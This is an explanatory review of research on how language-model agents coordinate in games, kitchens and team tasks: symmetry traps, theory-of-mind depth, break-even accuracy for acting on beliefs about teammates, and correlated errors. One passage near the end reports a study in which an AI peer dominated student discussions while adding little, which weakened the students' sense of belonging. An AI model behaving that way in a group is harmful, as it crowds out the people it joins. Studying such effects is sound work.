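In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), 17 language models played Hanabi directly, without writing a program. The score of a mixed pair reliably fell between the scores each model got when playing with copies of itself. Mixed pairs of agents trained by self-play often score much lower than either agent does with copies of itself, so the language models probably rely less on private conventions.

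### Two robots and one goal

Copies of the same model have a lot in common even if they have never met, and this can be enough to settle a conflict. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, placed two to six simulated robots on a grid with an equal number of goals. Each robot had its own copy of a language model and had to reach a different goal, and the team finished when the last robot arrived. The robots exchanged rankings of the goals once. If two or more still chose the same goal, each was asked separately which robot should have it.

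In one example, robot R1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while R2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both robots' first choice is G. If both name R1 to take G, R2 has to walk to H and the team needs 8 steps. The team needs only 5 steps if both name R2 and R1 walks to H, so R1 should give up G even though it is closer.

The researchers turn this into a game in which both robots receive the same payoff, the number of steps with a minus sign.

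| | R2 names R1 | R2 names R2 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 names R1 | −8 | −10 |
| R1 names R2 | −11 | −5 |

If each robot names itself, they clash, and the payoff is the longer distance to G plus a penalty of 6. If each names the other, nobody takes G, and the payoff is the longer distance to H plus a penalty of 3. The penalties affect only the game's scoring and don't delay the robots.

To judge a choice, Sinishaw and colleagues compare its payoff with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Agreeing on R2 is one equilibrium. Agreeing on R1 is another, because a robot that switched alone would lower the payoff from −8 to −10 or −11. In a third, R1 names itself 75% of the time and R2 names R1 62.5% of the time. R2 then expects 0.75 × (−8) + 0.25 × (−11) = −8.75 from naming R1 and 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × (−5) = −8.75 from naming itself, so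 it has no reason to change. The same holds for R1. The study uses the worst equilibrium as its benchmark, here −8.75, and calculates

s = (u − N) / (O − N) if u is at least N

s = (u − N) / (N − W) if u is below N

where u is the payoff, N the benchmark, and O and W the best and worst possible payoffs. Agreeing on R2 scores 1, and agreeing on R1 scores (−8 + 8.75) / (−5 + 8.75) = 0.20. The clash scores −0.56, and leaving G to nobody scores −1.

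The benchmark is easy to beat, since robots that named a winner by tossing a coin would average a payoff of −8.5. The agreement rates are more informative. Across 8,511 conflicts, five of seven small open models agreed on the first attempt more than 90% of the time, with the two Gemma 4 models agreeing in 96.6% and 99.0% of cases. Two Llama models agreed in only 70.7% and 60.6%. Most conflicts involved two robots, which would agree 50% of the time by tossing coins, so the weakest model did little better than chance.

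Agents can agree every time by following a fixed rule that always gives the goal to the lowest-numbered robot. In the example, that rule would choose R1 and make the team three steps slower. Letting the models choose instead reduced the average finishing time for all seven models, by between 0.28 and 2.76 steps. The Gemma teams averaged just under 14 steps, compared with 13.2 for the best possible assignment. But the prompts supplied the distances and payoffs, so a short program could also have picked the better robot. The study doesn't compare the models with such a program, and its results may come more from two copies doing the same calculation than from either one reasoning about the other.

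### The symmetry trap

Making the same calculation is a disadvantage when agents need to do different things. *Theory of Scene*, the 2026 study that also examined the Collab-Overcooked kitchen, calls this problem the symmetry trap. Its benchmark, DivvyBench, gives two copies of a model ten steps to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. The agents choose at the same time, without messages. A heavy ball needs both agents, but a light ball needs exactly one, so if both reach for a light ball, neither gets it.

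For light balls, there is a limit on how well two agents can do if they choose independently and with the same probabilities. Let pₖ be the probability of choosing ball k. The agents choose the same ball with probability Σpₖ². A sum of squares can't be negative, so

Σ(pₖ − 1/8)² = Σpₖ² − 1/8 ≥ 0

They therefore choose different balls at most 87.5% of the time. They reach this limit only by choosing all eight balls equally often, and then they meet on a heavy ball just 12.5% of the time. To meet every time, both must always choose one particular ball, but then they never split up, so no single set of probabilities works for both kinds of ball.

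This limit doesn't explain why the agents failed with light balls, however. Agents choosing at random would split up with probability 7/8, then 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2 as the balls disappeared. They would finish in the minimum four steps only 27% of the time, but ten steps allow six collisions, so they would finish in time in about 98% of games.

One agent working alone would always finish, in eight steps. Pairs of Qwen3.5-35B, the main model in the study, finished only 40.7% of the time because both agents kept reaching for the same ball. With heavy balls, the same behavior led them to succeed 96.7% of the time.

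Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice before making its own raised success to 72.7% with light balls, where the agents had to split up. It lowered success to 86.7% with heavy balls, where they had to meet, even though the predictions were more accurate there. They were right more than 90% of the time with heavy balls and only about 30% of the time with light ones. Suppose each agent expects the other to take the red light ball. Both then reach for the blue one and collide. If only one of them switched to blue because of its prediction, they would split up.

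### Why copies can agree on a winner but not split up

The goal-assignment study is consistent with the symmetry trap because identical answers help agents coordinate in the study but hurt them in DivvyBench. In DivvyBench, each agent decides which ball to take, so two agents that give the same answer collide. In the goal-assignment study, each robot decides which robot should take the goal. If both answer "R2", R2 takes the goal and the other robot leaves it. The robots can therefore divide the work by agreeing, which copies of a model are good at.

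The robots managed to name a winner, but they needed one only because they had already chosen the same goal. Such conflicts occurred about 2.4 times per trial.

Results from the Gemma 4 family fit this explanation. Its two smaller models agreed on a winner at least 96.6% of the time, while pairs of a larger model, Gemma-4-26B, collected all the light balls in only 48.7% of games. A direct test would ask the same model both questions in the same situation.

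Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, earlier found the same pattern in simple games between copies of a model, using the same kind of score. Several open models did well when they had to choose the same action but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of two commercial models in the study, scored at least 0.86 in both kinds of game. The trap may therefore be much less serious for stronger models, which the DivvyBench experiments didn't include.

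### Dividing the work from a shared scene

*Theory of Scene* is named after its remedy, which applies the same idea to a whole task. Each agent works out a division of labour for the team and then takes its own part. It is prompted to decide whether each target needs everyone, only one agent, or several stages in order. Both agents then go through the targets in the same order. They take heavy balls together and divide the light ones by role, so the "Leader" might take the odd-numbered ones and the "Follower" the even-numbered ones.

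The roles are essential. When the researchers removed the labels and all randomness, the agents collected the light balls in only 0.7% of games. Calling the agents "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and calling them "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. Labels were useless without the new instructions, since an agent can't tell from the name "Leader" which balls belong to the leader.

The table compares different pairs. The last column is the share of steps in which the team collected nothing.

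| Pair | Light balls | Heavy balls | Both kinds | Wasted steps, light balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose directly | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 48.7% |
| Both predict their partner | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 35.6% |
| Both use Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 15.4% |
| Both use it, on different models (Qwen and Gemma) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Both use it, with the balls listed in different orders | 99.3% | 92.0% | 80.7% | 15.8% |
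| One uses it, the other chooses directly | 100% | 98.0% | 94.0% | 36.2% |
| One uses it, the other predicts | 100% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 7.9% |

Success with light balls is weak evidence of coordination here, since agents choosing at random would nearly always finish in time. Wasted steps are a better measure. Agents choosing at random would waste about a quarter of their steps, so two agents using Theory of Scene clearly do better than chance at splitting up. Random choices would also almost never collect eight heavy balls in ten steps, so the combined results are impressive. Hayler and colleagues' instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions did badly on this benchmark, with 36.0% success when both kinds of ball were present. Any division of the light balls between two agents could be reversed, so the instruction rules out every division.

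Whether the method would work with different partners depends on how different they are. Changing the partner's model had no effect when the new model was capable enough and had the same instructions. A partner without the instructions also did surprisingly well, although one that chose directly wasted more steps with light balls than random choosers would. The agents could see each failed step and try something else, which would help less in a task where one collision does lasting damage.

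The researchers didn't combine a different model with different instructions, and they didn't test people or a partner that follows a rival rule, such as starting from the end of the list. Both agents also have instructions in their prompt to go through the targets in a common order and divide them by role, although the method is supposed to derive the division from the scene. Developers who adopted the same prompt would in effect be agreeing on a very general convention.

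The method also needs a scene that everyone can see. Two cooks on either side of a counter may each work out a sensible but different division of labour, because each knows things the other doesn't. An agent in that position has more reason to model its partner. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained agents to infer where an unfamiliar partner was and how it tended to behave while out of view. Their method had the highest average scores on three benchmarks among the methods they compared, and tests with people in one of the games supported the result.

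## When does modelling a teammate make the team better?

An agent that can infer what a teammate knows or wants still has to decide whether to act on the inference, and acting on a wrong one can leave the team worse off than waiting would. If the pantry cook puts out an onion because it expects its partner to need one, a correct guess saves the team time. But if the partner needs a dish for finished soup instead, the onion only takes up counter space. Researchers have begun to work out when modelling a teammate makes a team worse.

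### Asking agents to think about their teammates

In the 2023 bomb-defusing experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 teams finished in less than half as many rounds when each agent kept a written summary of its beliefs. The agents' accuracy on questions about what a teammate knew also rose from 60% to 80%. But the summary recorded facts about the task, such as the order in which to cut a bomb's wires, and not what teammates believed. Without it, the agents remembered only the rules and the last two rounds. With it, the share of invalid actions fell from 28% to 14%, so better memory could explain much of the gain. Li and colleagues suggested adding teammates' beliefs to the summary but did not test this.

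Later experiments asked agents directly to predict their partners' actions. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, a simulated robot and a simulated human, each controlled by a language model, did household tasks without exchanging messages. The researchers tested four models on 1,000 tasks, in four conditions that varied what the agents could learn about each other's activity and about the objects in the house. Telling the agents to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 percentage points. Letting them see what their partner was doing when both were in the same room was more useful. It reduced unnecessary work for every model, and for DeepSeek V3.2 the share of unnecessary actions fell from 38% to 28%.

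The researchers suspect that agents committed too early to their predictions. An agent that expects its partner to fetch a plate may not fetch it itself, so if the prediction is wrong, nobody does. Two details fit this explanation. Agents that made predictions did less unnecessary work in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so they were not getting in each other's way more. And as the DeepSeek robot's accuracy at predicting the type of action rose from 28% to 49%, the harm from predicting shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4. However, its accuracy rose because the agents had more information, which could have reduced the harm in other ways. The instruction to predict also listed the partner's possible actions, so the longer prompt may have caused some of the harm.

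Other results are mixed. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. They tested five older models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Writing down expectations about teammates sometimes helped the stronger models, but the weaker ones often made false predictions and so coordinated badly. But *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that theory-of-mind prompts moved agents closer to the best outcome for the group in a set of economic games, whereas asking them to reason step by step had no effect. In one of these, a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Thinking about the others may make an agent more willing to contribute, even if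 it can't accurately predict what they will do.

*TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why prompts alone achieve so little. Pairs of agents running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 94.7 points across three Overcooked kitchens. Prompting an agent to consider its partner's goals and likely next actions added 1.7 points, while telling it the partner's actual intention and next action added 23.0. Knowing the partner's plans evidently helped a lot, but the prompt hardly improved the agent's knowledge of them. In a separate test with six options, the prompt raised the agent's accuracy at predicting its partner's next action only from 55% to 56%.

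The researchers then trained the model to predict its partner's reasoning compressed into ten internal vectors instead of written as text. This raised its accuracy to 64% and its score by 12.0 points. It also did better with GPT-5.4 as a partner, although it had trained only with copies of Qwen3-8B.

### Two agents that reason to the same depth

An agent that reasons carefully about its partner can still fail if the partner reasons the same way. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show this in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* with a game in which two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds. They earn 5 points each time their choices differ and nothing when they match, so the maximum is 75. In the simplest version, each agent sees only what its partner chose in the previous round.

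The researchers built agents of order 0, 1 and 2 by prompting Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model. Suppose both agents have just chosen A.

- **Two order-0 agents:** Each treats its partner's last choice as a fixed feature of the situation and switches to B. Now both are at B, so both switch back to A. They alternate in step and score 0.
- **Two order-1 agents:** Each expects its partner to be an order-0 agent that will switch to B, so it stays at A. Both stay at A for the whole game and score 0.
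- **One of each:** The order-0 agent switches to B. The order-1 agent expects this and stays at A. Neither then has a reason to move, so they score 75.

An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, as an order-1 agent would, so it switches. In this game, it therefore behaves exactly like an order-0 agent. It scores 75 points with an order-1 partner and 0 with a partner of order 0 or 2. Two agents tossing coins would average 37.5 points, so a badly matched pair would do better to choose at random than to reason about each other.

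Mu and colleagues call two agents aligned when their orders differ by one. They tested the idea in two small grids, where agents had to pass each other to reach their goals, and in a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. In the second grid, one agent had to move away from its own goal to let the other through. The table gives average points in the choice game and average steps in the other tasks, counting a failed run as the maximum of 30 or 100 steps. For mixed pairs, the figures are averaged across both ways of assigning the agents to positions.

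| Orders | Choice game (points) | First grid (steps) | Second grid (steps) | Overcooked (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |

The effect is very large, but these tasks are especially sensitive to it. In each task, one agent has to give way while the other goes ahead, so agents that reason alike fail because they choose the same action. *Theory of Scene* describes this as a symmetry trap. The results for orders 0 and 2 show that agents can also choose the same action when their reasoning differs.

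Matching orders mattered less when Mu and colleagues repeated the game with three options, where any two different choices earn points, and made the model's output more random. Pairs of orders 0 and 1 still did best, with about 74 points. But pairs of orders 1 and 2, which count as aligned, averaged 54 points, while mismatched pairs of orders 0 and 2 averaged 65. Choosing at random would earn 50. Because both changes were made together, the experiment doesn't show which one weakened the effect.

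### Estimating the partner's order

If success depends on the partner's theory-of-mind order, an agent could try to learn it. The adaptive agent that Mu and colleagues built predicts what a partner of each order would do next. It then picks the best response to the prediction for the order whose predictions have been wrong least often so far.

This agent scored 75 in the choice game with partners of order 0 or 2, and 70 with an order-1 partner. It starts by assuming that its partner is order 0, so it acts as an order-1 agent. When the partner is also order 1, the pair loses the first round before the agent corrects itself. In Overcooked, the agent took 44 to 52 steps with each type of partner, about as few as the aligned pairs.

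Two copies of the adaptive agent scored 0. Both start by assuming an order-0 partner, so both stay where they are. Each sees the other stay, concludes that it is dealing with an order-1 agent, and switches. They keep revising their estimates at the same time until the game ends. A second version of the agent avoids this by choosing among the orders at random, with less weight on those that have predicted badly. Two copies of this version eventually make different assumptions, and they averaged 68 points when each remembered only the last round. The randomness lowers the score by about two points with most other partners.

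The adaptive agent was less impressive outside this set of partners. Mu and colleagues also had it play Overcooked with conventional programs. Averaged over different partners, it took 48 steps, compared with 56 for an order-1 agent and 49 for a conventional program that had learned by trial and reward. When Sivakumaran and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B in their own three kitchens, it added 4.2 points to the score, more than the simple prompt added but far less than the 23.0 points from knowing the partner's actual plan. A partner's order helps predict how it will respond to a conflict, but most of what a cook needs to know about its partner, such as whether it is about to fetch a dish, has little to do with its order.

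### How often can an agent afford to be wrong?

Suppose that acting on a correct belief about a teammate gains 1 point, acting on a wrong one changes the score by ℓ points, and doing nothing leaves it unchanged. If a is the probability that the belief is correct, the average gain from acting is

B = a + (1 − a)ℓ

If ℓ is zero or positive, a wrong belief does no harm and acting always pays. If ℓ is negative, the agent breaks even when B = 0. Solving for a gives

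a* = |ℓ| / (1 + |ℓ|)

The break-even accuracy is 2/3 when ℓ = −2 and 90% when ℓ = −9. Acting on a belief helps on average only if the belief is correct more often than that. To judge whether an agent should act on its beliefs, we therefore need to know both how accurate they are and how much harm its mistakes do.

In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) used this formula and then measured break-even accuracy in three simulated tasks by giving agents beliefs that were wrong a known share of the time. In the first task, a coordinator assigns work to 12 workers, each with a hidden rule about which tasks suit it. In the second, agents of different levels gather food, and a group can collect an item only if its members' combined level is high enough. The third is a four-player version of Hanabi in which each player interprets hints by one of two conventions. In one convention,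 a colour hint means "play this" and a number hint means "keep these". The other reverses these meanings.

| Task | Cost of mistakes, from lowest to highest | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | From a wasted round to losing the worker for several rounds | 65.5% to 77.9% |
| Gathering food | Penalty for a failed attempt, from 0 to 1 | 32% to 64% |
| Hanabi | From five lives to one | 62.1% to 84.5% |

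The formula closely fits the results for assigning work. A break-even accuracy of 65.5% implies that a wrong assignment did 1.9 times as much harm as a right one did good, even when the only direct harm was a wasted round. This was because the workers chose reasonable tasks when left alone, so a wrong assignment disrupted work that was already going well. When the researchers simulated workers who did nothing without instructions, the break-even point disappeared, since even a poor coordinator was better than none.

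The type of mistake matters as well as the number of mistakes. When the coordinator confused two rules that call for the same type of task, its break-even accuracy was only 26.1%, whatever the penalty for a bad assignment, because those mistakes never triggered it. When it confused rules that call for different types, it had to be right 69.3% to 81.9% of the time to break even. In food gathering, a coordinator that underestimates an agent's level sends more helpers than necessary, which is wasteful but never makes the attempt fail.

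Real systems often made the less harmful mistakes. The researchers trained several small programs to identify the workers' rules, and these were right only 42% to 53% of the time, well below the thresholds for typical errors. Acting on their answers was still better than leaving the workers alone in 33 of 35 combinations of program and penalty, because fewer than 0.4% of the errors confused one type of task with another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled just under half the workers correctly and also improved the team's results at all three penalties tested. A 65.5% accuracy requirement would have ruled out all of these systems.

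The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but an agent can often ask its teammate instead. If ℓ = −2 again, and asking always gets the right answer but loses 0.1 points, then asking earns 0.9 points. Acting without asking is better only if a − 2(1 − a) is greater than 0.9, which requires an accuracy above 96.7%, compared with 66.7% when the alternative is doing nothing. When asking loses so few points, an agent should rarely rely on its own inference, and a benchmark that forbids questions will overstate how useful such inferences are in a team that can talk.

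### When teammates make the same mistake

So far each belief has counted separately, but a team acts on many beliefs, and one misleading event can make several of them wrong at once. Whether a team does better or worse when its errors occur together depends on the task.

If two beliefs are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.8² = 36%, and the probability that both are wrong is 0.2² = 4%. If the errors are fully shared, the beliefs are always right or wrong together, so both are wrong 20% of the time.

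| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| The team fails if either belief is wrong | 36% | 20% |
| The team fails only if both are wrong | 4% | 20% |

The first row might describe two cooks preparing parts of one dish, where either can ruin it by misreading the order. Sharing errors helps them because two mistakes on the same dish ruin only one dish. The second row might describe two cooks watching a pot, where either can save the soup. Sharing errors hurts them because the second cook no longer catches what the first one misses. Accuracy is 80% in all four cells of the table.

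Hanabi mostly resembles the second row. Each player has three teammates who could give it a useful hint, and it usually loses its most important cards only if all three misunderstand its convention. Beaumaster and Schrater compared beliefs that were wrong independently for each teammate with beliefs that were wrong for all three at once. With five lives and 65% accuracy, acting on beliefs with independent errors gained the team 9% of the benefit that perfect beliefs would bring, while acting on beliefs with shared errors lost it 24%. Shared errors raised the break-even accuracy from 62.1% to 72.8%.

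The researchers also prove a general result. Suppose wrong beliefs improve or worsen each other's effects, and a team whose beliefs are all wrong does worse than it would with no beliefs. Then there are two systems with the same accuracy, one of which helps the team while the other harms it, so no rule based only on accuracy can classify both correctly. The proof doesn't show how wide a range of accuracies this applies to, but in Hanabi with five lives the range covers at least the ten points between the two break-even values.

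They had expected shared errors to help when the players had only one life, because a single misreading can then end the game and shared errors mean fewer teammates are misunderstood. But the loss of backup cancelled out this benefit.

### Better models with the same blind spots

Copies of one language model are likely to share errors. To measure this, Beaumaster and Schrater had five models read the first two rounds of 250 Hanabi games and infer which convention each player followed. They sampled four answers from each model and treated each sample as a separate teammate. The table covers only players who had received a hint, since the others had given no evidence of their convention.

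| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy misreads the player | 32% | 11% |
| Three copies all misread the player | 16% | 9% |
| The same, if errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| Effective number of observers | 1.64 | 1.11 |

The last row shows how many independent observers with the same accuracy would all fail as rarely as the three copies do. If n such observers each err with probability e, they all err with probability eⁿ, so

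n = ln(probability that all three copies err) / ln(probability that one errs)

For GPT-5.4-mini, the unrounded figures give ln(0.158) / ln(0.324) = 1.64. Opus 5.5 is much more accurate, but two extra copies of it add little protection. When one copy misread a player, the other three also misread that player 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model always misreads 10% of players, and for another 30% each copy independently has an even chance of being right. One copy errs 10% + 15% = 25% of the time, and three copies all err 10% + 30% × 1/8, or about 14% of the time. Now suppose a better model reads the uncertain 30% correctly but still misreads the same 10%. The error rate for one copy falls from 25% to 10%, while the rate at which all three err falls only from about 14% to 10%.

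Some of the shared errors come from the evidence and not the models. If a player behaves misleadingly, every careful reader will reach the same wrong conclusion. The researchers estimated how often copies would fail together if some players were harder to read than others, and found that this difference in difficulty explained most of the effect. It explained all of the effect for GPT-5.4-mini, but copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as the estimate. Three human readers judging images, emotions or forecasts were also all wrong at least 2.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

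The remedy depends on the cause of the errors, and using different models can help only with errors specific to one model. Teams of four different Claude models jointly misread a player 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for teams of Opus 5.5 copies, even though the mixed team's members made more errors individually. More reasoning did not make Opus 5.5 more accurate, although it used 13 times as many tokens at its highest effort setting.

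When players are hard to read, a team needs more evidence about them or should wait for it before acting on its beliefs. When a player had received no hint, the models usually guessed whichever convention came first in the prompt, so the copies shared an error that had no basis. The researchers also tested a rule for an ordinary program that inferred conventions from how players responded to hints. Until the program had some evidence about a teammate, players gave only hints that were safe under both conventions. In all 30 conditions, this rule did better than acting on every belief, and after a single round of observation it turned a clear loss into a gain.

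Studies of other subjects have also found that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open models on estimating quantities that are hard to look up. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of the same model reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, so the thirty were equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimators. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team of copies by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. Mixing five similarly accurate models reduced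 the error by 6.6%, though no mixture beat the best single model.

Neither study involved inferring what teammates were thinking, but together they make it unlikely that the Hanabi result is specific to that game. The debate result also suggests that, in teams of agents, agreement after discussion is weak evidence that copies have understood a teammate correctly, since they would often agree even when wrong.

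### The Blind-Spot Gate

Beaumaster and Schrater propose testing whether a particular team should act on a particular model's beliefs, instead of testing only the model's accuracy. Their method, the Blind-Spot Gate, has three steps.

1. Run the simulated task with correct beliefs, then replay it with one belief changed to a wrong one, and then with two. This measures what each error costs and whether two errors together cost more or less than the sum of the two.
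2. Have the model infer the beliefs from recorded play, and count how often each is wrong and how often each pair is wrong together.
3. Combine these into an estimate of the benefit, and let the team act on the beliefs only if the estimate is positive.

The estimate is

B̂ = b₀ + Σ qᵤcᵤ + Σ qᵤᵥIᵤᵥ

where b₀ is the benefit with every belief correct, qᵤ is the probability that belief u is wrong, and cᵤ is the change in benefit when only u is wrong. qᵤᵥ is the probability that u and v are both wrong, and Iᵤᵥ is the extra change when they are.

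Suppose a team scores 1 point if both of its beliefs are correct, and loses 1 point for each error plus 2 more if both are wrong. It then scores 1 with no errors, 0 with one and −3 with two. If each belief is wrong 30% of the time and the errors are independent, both are wrong 9% of the time. The estimate is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.09 × 2 = 0.22, so the team should act. If the errors always occur together, both beliefs are wrong 30% of the time. The estimate is then 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.20, so the team should not act, although the model's accuracy is the same.

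The researchers first compared the gate with accuracy thresholds in 57 combinations of language-model team and task setting. They randomly split the episodes in half 20 times, each time using one half to make the decisions and the other to check them. Accuracy thresholds let through an average of 3.2 clearly harmful combinations per split, while the gate let through none. The gate rejected more combinations that would have helped (an average of 9.3, compared with 7.5 for accuracy thresholds), but fewer that were clearly helpful (2.0, compared with 5.0).

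The researchers developed the gate on these same teams, so its results with other systems are better evidence. For the small programs that identified workers' rules, accuracy thresholds rejected all 21 combinations, while the gate approved about 19, nearly all of them helpful. For the conventional Hanabi program, accuracy thresholds approved something clearly harmful in 17 of 20 data splits, and the gate did so in one.

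That one case contradicted a prediction. Beaumaster and Schrater wrote down 73 predictions before running their tests, of which 48 held, 3 held in part, 21 failed and one had no score. They wrongly predicted, for example, that shared errors would help players with one life and that allowing for three simultaneous errors would improve the gate. Most of the predictions behind the main claims held, including that break-even accuracy rises as mistakes become more harmful and that copies of Claude models fail together far more often than independent observers would. But more than a quarter of the predictions failed, so the theory is a better guide to the direction of an effect than to the details of a new task.

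The gate also does not account for groups of three or more errors, which makes it unreliable when a model makes many related mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 made about eight errors per episode when assigning work. Its errors followed a consistent pattern that happened to suit the task, so the model helped the team when mistakes had minor consequences, but the gate's recommendation was not to use it.

The break-even formula applies to any decision where one can put rough values on being right, being wrong and doing nothing. The measured thresholds and the gate apply much more narrowly, because all three tasks have a short list of things to infer about each teammate, a known right answer for each, and a sensible way for the team to carry on without inferring anything. The language-model experiments used essentially one prompt. A fixed program chose the actions based on the models' inferences, so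 the experiments don't show how a model would act on its own beliefs or whether discussion would correct them.

The gate needs a simulator in which an evaluator can change one belief and replay the game. Nobody can do this for a team of agents writing software, where one belief might be that a colleague has already tested a function. The alternative is to run the team with and without teammate modelling and compare the results. In Hanabi, this comparison led to worse decisions than the gate with 20 games or fewer, equally good decisions with about 40, and better decisions with 80 or more.

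## Do the findings carry over to human teammates and everyday work?

Researchers usually test agents with other programs, because programs are cheap to run and behave consistently. People adapt to an agent, tire of it, bring habits from working with other people, and form opinions about what it understands. Everyday jobs are also longer than games, and when a team fails, it can be hard to tell whether it struggled with the teamwork or with the job itself.

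### Trained with copies, tested with people

Much of the concern about human partners goes back to *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the research version of Overcooked. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves scored well together but did much worse with people, because they had learned to rely on a partner that played as they did. The researchers also trained a program to imitate recordings of people playing together, and agents that practised with this program generally did better with real people.

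Tests with simulated partners can also underestimate how well an agent will do with people. In *Watch-And-Help*, a helper with the wrong goal did less harm to people than to the simulated partner. Cross-play scores between programs are therefore only a rough guide to how an agent will do with a person.

In *ChatBench*, a language model's accuracy on its own also did not predict how accurate people were when they used it. Over 7,336 conversations, people answered 396 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for models, by talking to one of two models.

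Part of the difference may lie with the person. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025), Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann estimated how well each of 667 people solved problems alone and with an AI. People who were better at taking another's perspective did better with the AI, but no better alone. This is a correlation, and such people may just explain a problem more fully when they ask for help. The finding also concerns the person's theory of mind, so it doesn't show whether the agent's matters.

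### Feeling understood by an agent

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of giving an AI agent theory of mind. In a version of Overcooked, 68 people made burgers in real time with an agent running GPT-4o mini, a small model of that year. Each person played with the agent both with and without a module that inferred the person's state of mind from their actions and messages and adjusted the agent's behaviour to match. The researchers also varied whether both partners, only one or neither could send messages.

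The theory-of-mind module made no significant difference to the team's performance, but with it, people understood the agent better and felt that it understood them better. They based that feeling mostly on what the agent did and less on what it said, and they tended to feel understood when it adapted its actions to theirs.

The experiment found no significant effect on performance, but it could easily have missed a small benefit. With 68 people each trying both versions, it had an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about (1.96 + 0.84) / √68 = 0.34 standard deviations of the difference between a person's two scores. GPT-4o mini was also a weak model by current standards, and a better one might have made more useful inferences. Still, a developer who only asked people whether the agent understood them would have concluded that the module worked, without any evidence that it got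 more burgers served.

Teams did worse when both partners could send messages. Most participants felt that talking added to their workload, and they tended to overlook messages while cooking. In many tests of language models, the game pauses while the agents write to each other, so those tests can understate the effort that messaging takes for people.

An agent can also change how people treat each other. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes an experiment by Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, in which 33 small groups of students discussed whether to send a rescue team to a stranded climber. In 16 of the groups, one of the three members was an AI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and instructed to act as a peer. It talked more than anyone else in every group it joined and contributed the least new information. The two students in its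 group responded less to each other than students in the other groups did, and reported a weaker sense of belonging and status. The cause may be how much the AI talked, since a very talkative student might have had the same effect. Either way, a test that uses only artificial partners cannot detect this effect.

### Tracing what each teammate believes

People on a team can understand their task differently without noticing. Psychologists call the understanding they have in common a shared mental model. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz propose a way to trace this shared model through a conversation and find errors in a record of it.

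The study used recordings of pairs of people on a search task. One person, the searcher, walked through rooms looking for coloured boxes. The other, the director, was elsewhere with an incomplete map, and the two talked over an audio link. For six conversations, totalling 1,142 utterances, annotators recorded after each utterance what each person believed, wanted and had committed to do. Two annotators did this with video from the searcher's head camera, and their record served as the reference. Three language models (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma) and a pair of people made records from the words alone. Another language model then looked for four types of discrepancy.

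| Discrepancy | Example |
|---|---|
| Belief contradiction | The searcher believes the green box is in room 3, and the director believes it is in room 2 |
| False belief | The record has the director believing that room 3 holds a green box, when the director believes it holds a pink one |
| Unsupported belief | The record gives the searcher a goal that the reference neither confirms nor rules out |
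| Omission | The director decides to send the searcher to corridor 2, and the record does not mention it |

If B, F, U and O are the numbers of each type in a conversation of N utterances, the discrepancy score is

s = (w₁B + w₂F + w₃U + w₄O) / N

An evaluator can use the weights to penalize a contradiction more than an omission, though Kowalyshyn and Scheutz set them all to 1. They then rescale the scores so that the best record in the comparison gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A record that scores 1 therefore has the fewest discrepancies in that comparison, but it could still be poor.

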